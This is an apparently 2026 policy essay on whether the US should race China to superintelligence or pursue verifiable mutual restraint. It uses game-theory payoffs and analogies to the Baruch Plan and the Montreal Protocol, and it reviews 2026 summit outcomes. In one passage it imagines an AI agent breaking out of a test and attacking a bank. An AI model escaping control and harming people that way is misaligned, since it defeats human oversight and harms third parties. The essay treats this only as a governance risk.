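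The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude the opposite, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Either view can be right, depending on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. The one that comes out ahead gains 40 and the other loses 40. If both race, they are equally likely to win. If a system escaped control, each would lose 200, whichever had built it.

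| | Low danger: 5% chance of disaster if one races, 10% if both do | High danger: 25% if one races, 40% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| You race, the rival holds back | +30 | −10 |
| You hold back, the rival races | −50 | −90 |
| Both race | −20 | −80 |

When the danger is low, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off than if both had held back. When the danger is high, winning alone is a bad outcome, because the winner also suffers from the disaster. Each side then prefers to hold back if the other does, but would still race if it thought the other was racing, since its payoff would be −80 instead of −90.

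High danger therefore makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, so she proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Aschenbrenner's objection still applies if inspectors could miss a secret project, and his conclusion holds if either government thinks the danger is low.

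Aschenbrenner expects dramatic American advances and trillion-dollar data centres to alert the Chinese leadership to superintelligence, so by his own account the American effort would help create the competitor it is meant to beat. Defenders of the race can fairly reply that the money to be made from AI would have attracted China anyway. But a government that announces it wants permanent dominance gives its rival another reason to race.

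Racing first also makes the rival less likely to believe later offers to slow down. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), dismissed the September appeals as a way to preserve American companies' market dominance, noting that the same companies were still adding computing power and releasing models. China has an interest in the dispute, but few governments would trust a proposal to slow down from a competitor that had not yet slowed.

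### Whether the lead can last

Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about what would keep the United States ahead. Amodei relies on chips. He wrote in January that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the decisive period would probably fall within those years. He concluded that refusing to sell China chips and chipmaking machines was perhaps the most important step available.

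Aschenbrenner also supported the chip controls, but thought China could get around them. In 2024 he estimated that China's best AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which a determined government could afford, since chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. He thought electricity would be the tighter constraint, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He expected the American advantage to come mainly from better algorithms, and warned that Chinese spies could easily steal them unless the laboratories greatly improved their security.

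The best reason to think a lead could last is what Amodei calls a runaway advantage. If each generation of AI helps to design the next, the country in front may pull further ahead. But by November he was asking for a legal limit on the speed of this process, because it could outpace people's ability to control the results. The mechanism most likely to make a lead permanent is therefore also the part of AI development he considers most dangerous, and following his advice would mean giving it up.

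Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, distinguishes two kinds of lead, reaching superintelligence first and supplying the models that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead on the second, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Leavy uses this to argue against slowing down, but it also weakens the idea that an American victory would let Washington set the rules. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, and a government that relies on one has less to lose by refusing American terms.

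A lead might also provoke an attack. Aschenbrenner concedes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous" at the start. A country that saw its rival about to gain a permanent lead would have a strong reason to disable the rival's data centres while it still could. He proposes offering the loser a deal once the outcome is clear, so that it does not try something desperate. The offer would have to come after the loser had given up hope of winning but before it decided to attack, and the leader may not be able to tell when that is.

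### Whether the leader would use the time

People who worry about AI safety support the race mostly because a lead could give a country time for safety work. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of two years with one of two months. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safer and still be 18 months in front. A country two months ahead would not stop, because doing so for six months would put it four months behind. Amodei similarly described the lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

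The difficulty is that the leading country wants above all to keep its lead. Aschenbrenner says that if progress is fast enough, a lead of months might be decisive. A government that believed him would hesitate to give up a six-month lead, especially as it would never know exactly how far behind its rival was. The more power AI offers, the more the leader seems to lose with each month of delay.

The lead also belongs to several competing companies, each afraid to pause alone, and no American law makes them slow down together.

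In January Amodei had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable", but in September he proposed using some of America's lead to slow down. Others who wanted America to win did not agree that it was time to do so. Leavy called slowing down "painful self-sabotage", and Trump said the country must keep its lead over China, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). Amodei replies that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. That depends heavily on the chip controls, which Washington had loosened the previous winter.

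The safety case for racing assumes that somebody will eventually choose to use the time gained by being ahead, but the people in a position to choose have mostly treated any use of it as a loss. One refusal does not prove that a leader would never slow down. Trump could change his mind after a worse incident, and another president might decide differently.

### What the winner would offer

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States, once it is clearly going to win, offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would stay out of their internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits. He cites nuclear weapons as the precedent. The United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for their agreement not to build bombs, an arrangement backed by American military power.

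The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 supports part of this argument. Nearly every country has joined it, even though it let five states keep their nuclear weapons, so weaker states do sometimes accept unequal rules and keep to them for decades.

But the United States had not won the nuclear arms race when it helped write that treaty. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads by then, and the two governments submitted identical drafts in 1967. The treaty limited other countries, while the two governments promised only to negotiate in good faith about their own arsenals. Aschenbrenner's own example of stable arms control, the cuts of the 1980s, also came when neither side could win. The two rivals therefore imposed some nuclear rules on other countries and accepted others as equals, but neither dictated rules to the other.

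China would be in the Soviet Union's position. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. This is closer to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules than to Aschenbrenner's terms, because the threat is meant to bring about limits on both sides.

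### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan. It drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a government study named for Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors alone could not police atomic energy, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all the dangerous activities, starting with uranium mines, and license the safe ones.

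Baruch added swift penalties for any country that broke the rules, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only once the system of control was working. It would release information in stages, for which Baruch gave no dates.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out the controls. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, almost four years before the date American intelligence had considered most likely.

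The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. The Soviet government also expected American allies to outvote it in any authority without a veto, and Acheson himself thought Baruch's additions would make Soviet agreement almost impossible. It did not help that the American military tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, or that a new law in August barred officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

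Stalin might well have refused any version. In 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and historians still disagree about whether better terms could have changed his mind.

The case supports the hope that a dominant state may offer to limit itself. The leader's offer would have ended its own monopoly and was more generous than anything Washington has proposed on AI, so sceptics of the "win first" argument should take it seriously. But the rival rejected the offer while far behind because it expected to catch up, and it caught up sooner than the leader thought possible.

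Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States had not really won in 1946. It had only about ten bombs, and the Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe. Superintelligence might leave a rival with no hope of catching up and therefore no reason to refuse. That is possible, but the lead would have to be more decisive than a monopoly on the atomic bomb, and the rival would have to recognise that it was beaten. If the rival did not, the leader would have to use force or give up, and the United States did not use force in the 1940s.

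### Ozone, where restraint came first

The United States did the reverse on ozone, banning most CFC spray cans five years before it began pressing other countries for controls. Domestic regulation, and the prospect of more, gave American firms a commercial reason to want worldwide limits.

Postponing limits on AI builds opposition to them, because every year of unrestricted growth adds investors, employees and government agencies that would lose from a later rule. If the United States waited until it had won the AI race, it would have to impose limits on an industry much richer and more closely tied to the military than today's.

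The spray-can ban did not persuade Europe to follow, and it did not reduce American military power. It is good evidence that a country can restrain itself first and still lead, but it does not show whether restraint would be safe when a rival might use the time to get ahead.

### One state with all the frontier AI

If one state won the race completely, it would make all the world's frontier AI, no other country could build it, and every other country would buy from it. That state could then limit its AI without fearing that a rival would keep going. Its limits would also be enough to protect everyone, which was never true of American limits on CFCs.

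In the earlier example, the large state would give up 100 to gain 120, but not if it also lost 50 in ground to rivals. A sole producer has no rivals, so it would give up only the 100. The benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory therefore predicts that it will limit its AI out of self-interest and let the rest of the world free ride. But unlimited AI would also give it more power over its customers. If it valued that extra power at more than 20, it would refuse the limit, even though the world as a whole would still gain from the limit.

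A state that can supply the whole benefit alone could limit itself without binding itself, by passing a domestic law that it could repeal whenever it liked, as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. It would not need a treaty, which would give other countries a say. The coercive version of the argument predicts a different kind of treaty, one that bans everyone else from building frontier AI but leaves the producer free to build it.

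Keohane's argument about institutions gives the clearest reason for a state that led in AI to accept a binding rule. It would accept one if it needed something from other states in return, such as a promise not to steal its models, attack its data centres or start their own programmes. It would also have a reason if it expected to lose its lead one day and wanted rules in place by then. The 1946 report made this case for atomic weapons, arguing that the American monopoly could not last.

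The argument for winning first therefore works best if the winner could still lose its lead. A leader that fears being overtaken has reasons to accept rules that limit it, but others would have to trust a permanent leader to do so.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei base that trust on democracy rather than on the distribution of power. They expect that China would use AI to dominate others if it won the race, and hope that American institutions would prevent the United States from doing the same. There are grounds for this hope, because courts, elections and a free press do restrain governments. But Amodei warns that AI needs so few people to operate it that a democratic government could use it to get around those safeguards. His list of actors to worry about puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second, and it also includes AI companies, including his own.

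## Which states could lead on AI limits now

No state had won the AI race by December 2026, so any state that led on limits would have to do so while it still had rivals. It would need enough power for its restraint or threats to matter, a government that wanted limits, and other states willing to follow. The United States had all three on ozone in 1987, although persuading other states took more than two years. The states with the most power in AI show little interest in binding limits, and the states most interested in them produce few frontier models.

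### Power in compute, chips and models

The American lead is largest in compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified was in the United States, and 15 per cent in China. Its data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and date from March 2025, but American companies have spent heavily since. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, most of it presumably on data centres. Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, promised about $53 billion over three years in February 2025, though it has since talked of spending more.

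Chinese laboratories are also short of good chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese customers could buy under licence and that they had ordered few. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Moonshot, the laboratory that makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

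The orders were small despite Chinese demand. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on the May 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Chinese AI companies wanted the H200 but that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases. Chinese officials disagreed about whether buying American chips would make China more dependent on the United States. If the officials who want independence prevail, China will have less compute for some years and Washington will gradually lose its best means of pressuring Chinese developers.

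The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI found that models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Both estimates leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the real gap is probably wider.

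The United States has a far larger share of AI compute than it had of world CFC consumption, which was about 30 per cent. But limits it adopted alone would achieve less in AI. The EPA expected American limits on CFCs to postpone most of the ozone loss for decades, even if no other country joined. If American AI companies stopped at today's level, Chinese companies could reach it within months and continue past it. They might progress a little more slowly without newer American models to learn from, but a government could not count on that.

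### What Washington would have to change

The Trump administration's position on limits did not change during its talks with China. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (Reuters in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent said in November that having American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

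American voters are more worried about the speed of AI development than their government is. In early October an Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The blogger josefely (2026) notes in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that majorities in both parties thought it was too fast. But these people may be worried about their electricity bills or jobs, and would not necessarily support a treaty with China.

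*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that restraint could make the United States safer. Other states might attack the United States if they believe AI could give it overwhelming power, even if they are wrong. The United States could lower this risk by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. Companies could keep building AI, since the promise would cover only how it is used. But adversaries would have to believe the promise, and the US government has made that harder by describing its aim as "unchallenged" dominance.

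Other states might well follow an American government that accepted the same limits it asked of them, since many depend on American chips and models. But the United States has lost credibility as a sponsor of common rules. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an administration that has cut back its own AI governance and attacked other governments and international bodies that try to coordinate theirs. In the ozone negotiations, Benedick could point to a US ban on CFC spray cans that was already in force.

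### China's offer

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and his government published a 13-point action plan for global AI governance. China wants the United Nations to have a central role. It promises poorer countries help with infrastructure and training, and supports open-source models, risk testing and sharing information about threats. It has not proposed a cap on compute or on what models can do.

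At the UN Security Council in September 2025, China endorsed multilateral oversight and Kratsios rejected it for the United States. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, from China Focus at the University of California, San Diego, calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier. That is a fair description of the American change, but China's position had changed less, because in 2023 it signed the Bletchley declaration and published its own governance initiative.

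NIPP, an American defence think tank, suspects that the rules China proposes would burden the United States more. It argues that China accepts the benefits of agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing them, whereas American courts apply treaties to firms as law. The objection is serious, but the ozone treaty's record only partly supports it. Chinese factories made banned CFCs in the 2010s, but the government acted against them after foreign scientists traced the emissions. The objection is therefore a good reason to refuse an agreement that nobody can check, but much less so if the agreement includes inspections.

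China already has some of the laws it would need to lead on AI limits. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register their models. No American law requires such a check before release. Chinese officials use the assessment mainly to control political content, but they could add tests for dangerous abilities to it.

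Lee thinks Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and expects it to pursue guardrails and faster deployment at the same time. Because China is behind, it cannot slow the frontier by holding back, but it can make any limit ineffective by refusing to join, as the European Community could have done on CFCs. Poorer countries might join an organisation that gave them technology and a say in its decisions. American allies are much less likely to, and without them and the United States it would cover China's laboratories but few others near the frontier.

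### The European Union's binding rules

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them. If a company used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule, it must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can require it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

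These are the sort of binding limits that Washington has refused, but they apply only to sales. A company can train any model it likes and use it internally without asking Brussels, and the Act exempts military and national security uses. In November 2025, after complaints that Europe was becoming uncompetitive, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products. The proposal left the duties on the most capable models in place, but the EU will have trouble persuading other governments to adopt the rest of the law while it is postponing part of it.

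The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's ability to set rules for the rest of the world the "Brussels effect", the title of her 2020 book. A company applies the strictest market's rules everywhere if that market is too large to give up and making separate versions would be expensive. AI partly fits. A developer trains a model once, so a safety test done to meet EU rules also protects users in Brazil. But companies can release a model later in Europe or not at all, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a model that handled images as well as text.

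Most large developers signed the voluntary code that the Commission published in 2025 to help them comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Chinese laboratories that sell mainly at home have even less reason to accept European rules.

The United States has also used its power against such rules, whereas in 1987 its diplomats pressed the Europeans to regulate ozone-depleting chemicals more strictly. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules or taxes he thought discriminated against American technology companies. He did not single out the AI Act, but European officials could see that he might target it next.

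When the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, the European Community produced as much of the CFCs as the United States, so it could force compromises. In AI, Europe has many customers but only one well-known developer of large models, the French company Mistral. Europe could probably shape an agreement between the United States and China, but could not replace one.

### Britain and the testing institutes

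Britain's influence comes from its expertise and from convening meetings. After the Bletchley summit, it co-hosted the next one with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments are the closest any international text has come to a limit on frontier AI, but they are not legally binding, and each company sets its own thresholds.

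Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, has tested frontier models since 2024, some before release. Companies take part voluntarily. The government renamed the institute in February 2025. China Focus argues that such changes of name are substantive, because "safety" suggests a risk that everyone shares and "security" suggests an advantage over somebody else. But the institute has kept studying how developers might lose control of their systems, so in this case the name changed more than the work.

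In November 2024 the American and British institutes and eight counterparts formed an international network. Perry World House reports that such bodies have since narrowed their work to cybersecurity and alignment, which means making models pursue the aims their makers intended. It points out that governments recognise the possibility of catastrophe in these areas, so they may be the most useful ones to keep. A treaty with limits on AI would need agreed tests, which the institutes could develop before politicians were ready to negotiate.

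The British government could not offer much beyond this. It promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Tolba and UNEP did much of the brokering on ozone, although they had no factories to give up. Britain could take on that role for AI, though China would see it as less neutral than a UN agency.

### Middle powers and the United Nations

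At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that own the largest data centres. Carney was talking mainly about sovereignty, which a country can pursue by building its own models as well as by limiting everyone's models.

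*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would restrict trade with countries that kept pursuing superintelligence, and the pressure would increase as more states joined. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules follow the same logic, but they had the backing of the United States.

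The states that supply AI chips would have the most power in such a coalition. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, and South Korean firms make most of the high-speed memory they need. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea agreed to cap shipments, the cap would affect American data centres as much as Chinese ones, and no other group of smaller states has comparable leverage over both superpowers.

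South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan are unlikely to use their control over chip supplies to limit AI. South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. In the DigiChina forum, Feifei Hung of the Asia Society wrote that Washington was using arms sales to Taiwan as leverage, and that the United States and China were increasingly deciding Taiwan's future in talks that excluded it. She thought any Taiwanese move that looked like hedging could cause friction with Washington. Taiwan would also give up its main source of income and its best protection if it withheld chips.

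Middle powers can still prepare an agreement that others might adopt. The five countries that formed the Toronto Group in 1983 had little power over the main producers of CFCs, but they had a proposal ready when the United States joined them.

The United Nations' AI bodies have modest mandates. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, but it limited both to non-military AI and told the panel to offer evidence without prescribing policy. The next month, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. As of December 2026, governments had not agreed on any.

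### The summits of 2026

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for a small group, because an agreement between them would cover most of the world's frontier AI. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries together. In 1986 Negroponte needed the United States, Japan and the European Community to reach 90 per cent of CFC production. On AI, two governments might reach a similar share.

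American and Chinese officials held a formal round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026.

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments were discussing a protocol on AI safety. Lee thought the recent progress was partly due to Anthropic, which had released its Mythos model only to a limited group because of its hacking ability. Chinese officials first treated the model as hype or as an excuse to deny technology to China, but then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from Chinese users and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thought this worry gave China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication.

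Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested that Washington consider helping China use such models to defend its infrastructure, so that a major country was not excluded. The Montreal Protocol's members made a comparable offer when they set up a fund to help poorer countries replace CFCs. But attackers can also use an AI model that finds weaknesses in a network, so it is much harder to share with a rival than a refrigerant is.

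Chinese and US officials discussed AI and trade the weekend before Xi visited Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the trade consultations as candid and constructive. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, had urged the two governments to talk about losing control of frontier models but warned against expecting a treaty.

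The United States and China did not conclude a treaty, but they set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese State Council's statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference is harmless, but it suggests the governments had not signed a common text.

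Beijing called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability between the countries depend less on the two leaders.

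On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next talks to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, the most specific result of the meeting.

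Bessent once described this pledge as requiring humans to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another time as covering only "major" operations. The difference could be very large in a war with thousands of small drones. The word "involved" is also loose, since it would include an officer who takes a few seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Even if they did, inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because a weapon can look the same whether or not its software waits for a human.

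### What the agreements do not limit

Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 restricts what their companies may build. They set no limit on compute and did not ban any kind of training or model release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development. Neither side agreed to inspections.

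The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the American government had not ordered the attack. However, Berkowitz reported that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify a message or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nobody outside the two governments knows whether an event like the July break-in at Hugging Face would now justify a message.

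Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China needed to make a habit of talking to each other. Such talks can come before limits. The Vienna Convention controlled no chemicals, and binding cuts followed two years later. But the Vienna conference set a target date for a protocol, and one of the largest producers was arguing for cuts. The American and Chinese leaders have set no such date. Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and Reuters expected it to deal with tariffs and the trade truce.

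### Is restraint rational for both?

Martin and Kelly argued on 17 November that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Theorists disagree about this, mostly over which assumptions to use in their models.

In the earlier example of two rivals, winning the race was worth 40, losing it cost 40, and a disaster cost each side 200. Suppose the rival holds back. A country that races alone gains 40 but takes on some chance, p, of losing 200. It does better to hold back too if

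p × 200 > 40

so restraint is stable when racing alone carries more than a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If a disaster would cost 2,000, because it might kill most of the population, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on every step of the argument and still reach opposite conclusions, because one thinks a disaster would be survivable.

The threshold can also rise. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when they know the technology is unsafe, because a disaster would ruin both sides but only the winner would gain supremacy. In the example, if winning were worth 200 and losing cost 200, the threshold would be 100 per cent, and only certain disaster would stop the race. This is the strongest case against Martin and Kelly, but it holds only if the prize is as large as the loss from a disaster. A government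 that expected to survive second place, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, would not weigh the stakes that way.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in *Fortune* (2026), describe the competition as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other cooperates, but settles for the hare if he doubts his partner. The model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) is bleaker. In it, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but if they play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other.

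Governments deal with each other repeatedly, though, and inspections can change the result even when neither side is very afraid. Take the case of low danger, where racing alone carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. A country that cheats on an agreement without being noticed comes out 30 ahead. If inspectors catch it early, the rival starts racing as well and each side ends up with −20. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating does not pay when

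(1 − q) × 30 − q × 20 < 0

that is, when q is above 60 per cent. Inspectors would not have to find every secret project, but they would have to find most of them before they produced a useful lead. If a cheat kept part of its lead after discovery, they would need to do better than that.

Martin and Kelly also claim that outsiders could verify limits on frontier development, and their conclusion depends more on this claim than on the game theory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such limits might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of training runs and stopped dangerous research, while people kept the AI applications they already had. Because the members would not trust each other, much of the plan concerns verification, including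 tracking AI chips. Inspectors would find it far harder to tell whether a few researchers had found a way to do the same training with a tenth of the compute.

The small gap between the countries' models may help negotiations. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that a truce in a race for a powerful military technology makes more sense the closer the race is. If both states reach the technology at about the same time, the balance of power stays roughly the same, but a state with a long lead has more to lose from a truce. By this argument, the present gap of several months is better for negotiations than the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted, although a close race also gives each side less time to spare.

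*The Selfish Moratorium*, a post by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a pause can sometimes serve a state's own interests, but acknowledges that whether the conditions for restraint hold today is a separate question. Martin and Kelly are probably right that the United States and China would both be better off with limits they could verify. To accept limits, Trump and Xi would have to believe that the danger is high or that inspections would work, and neither has said anything publicly to suggest that he believes either strongly enough. Each would also have to accept that the other might gain more from the deal.

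### The theory's predictions for AI

Each version of hegemonic stability theory implies something about how states should have behaved on AI since 2023.

| Version | Prediction for AI | Events since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent hegemon (Kindleberger) | The United States limits its own companies early and puts up with some free riding | It set no limits and gave competition with China as a reason |
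| Coercive hegemon (Gilpin and Krasner) | The United States uses its chips and its market to make others accept rules that suit it | It used chip controls to protect its lead, and tariff threats to discourage foreign regulation |
| Small group (Snidal) | The United States and China act together and insist on checking each other | They held three summits in 2026 and agreed on no limits or inspections |
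| Institutions (Keohane) | Existing rules outlast the leader's interest in them | Governments had no binding global rule on frontier AI to preserve |
| Rivalry (Webb and Krasner) | Cooperation stays among allies, and rivals refuse it | Washington rejected its allies' texts and set up an incident channel with China |

The benevolent version of the theory does worst. Its defenders could answer that the United States is not a hegemon in AI, and the gap between models gives them some support. In compute, however, the United States is more dominant than Britain was in nineteenth-century trade. The theory's defenders could also count the loss of position relative to China as part of the cost, and the supply condition would then predict the American refusal. But this makes the cost depend on what China does, so the theory can explain little until someone has also explained Chinese behaviour.

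The coercive version of hegemonic stability theory describes American methods well. Washington has used licences, tariffs and access to technology to get what it wanted from other states, as Krasner's hegemon did with trade, but it has mostly wanted to avoid common rules. A hegemon that does not want limits can obstruct them more effectively than any other state. The theory's founders paid little attention to this because they assumed the leader would want the system to work.

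The rivalry version of the theory fits events under Biden, who cooperated with allies on safety and kept chips from China. Trump reversed part of this pattern. He refused to sign the Paris statement, which most American allies had accepted, and dropped the diffusion rule, which gave privileges to 18 close allies. Yet he met Xi three times in a year and agreed to exchange warnings about AI. The most likely explanation is that only China can cause the kind of incident that would frighten the US government. Such an agreement is closer to Cold War arms control than to the trade rules the theory grew out of.

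The events of 2026 also bear on whether power or will matters more. The American lead over China changed little that year, but the government came to see AI as more dangerous, first because of the hacking ability of Mythos and then because of the July break-in. The June order on testing followed the release of Mythos, and the accord with companies and the channel with China followed the break-in. Policy therefore changed when the perception of danger changed, as it did on ozone after the 1988 measurements. However, all of these steps were voluntary or unspecific, and the approaching midterm elections gave Trump another motive.

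### The ozone treaty under a hostile president

Ozone has provided a partial test of Keohane's claim that rules can survive the leader's loss of interest. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs, the gases that had replaced many CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty became part of climate policy as well. Trump himself signed a law in December 2020 to cut American HFCs by 85 per cent over 15 years, with strong support from the companies that make HFC substitutes. The Senate approved the 2016 amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

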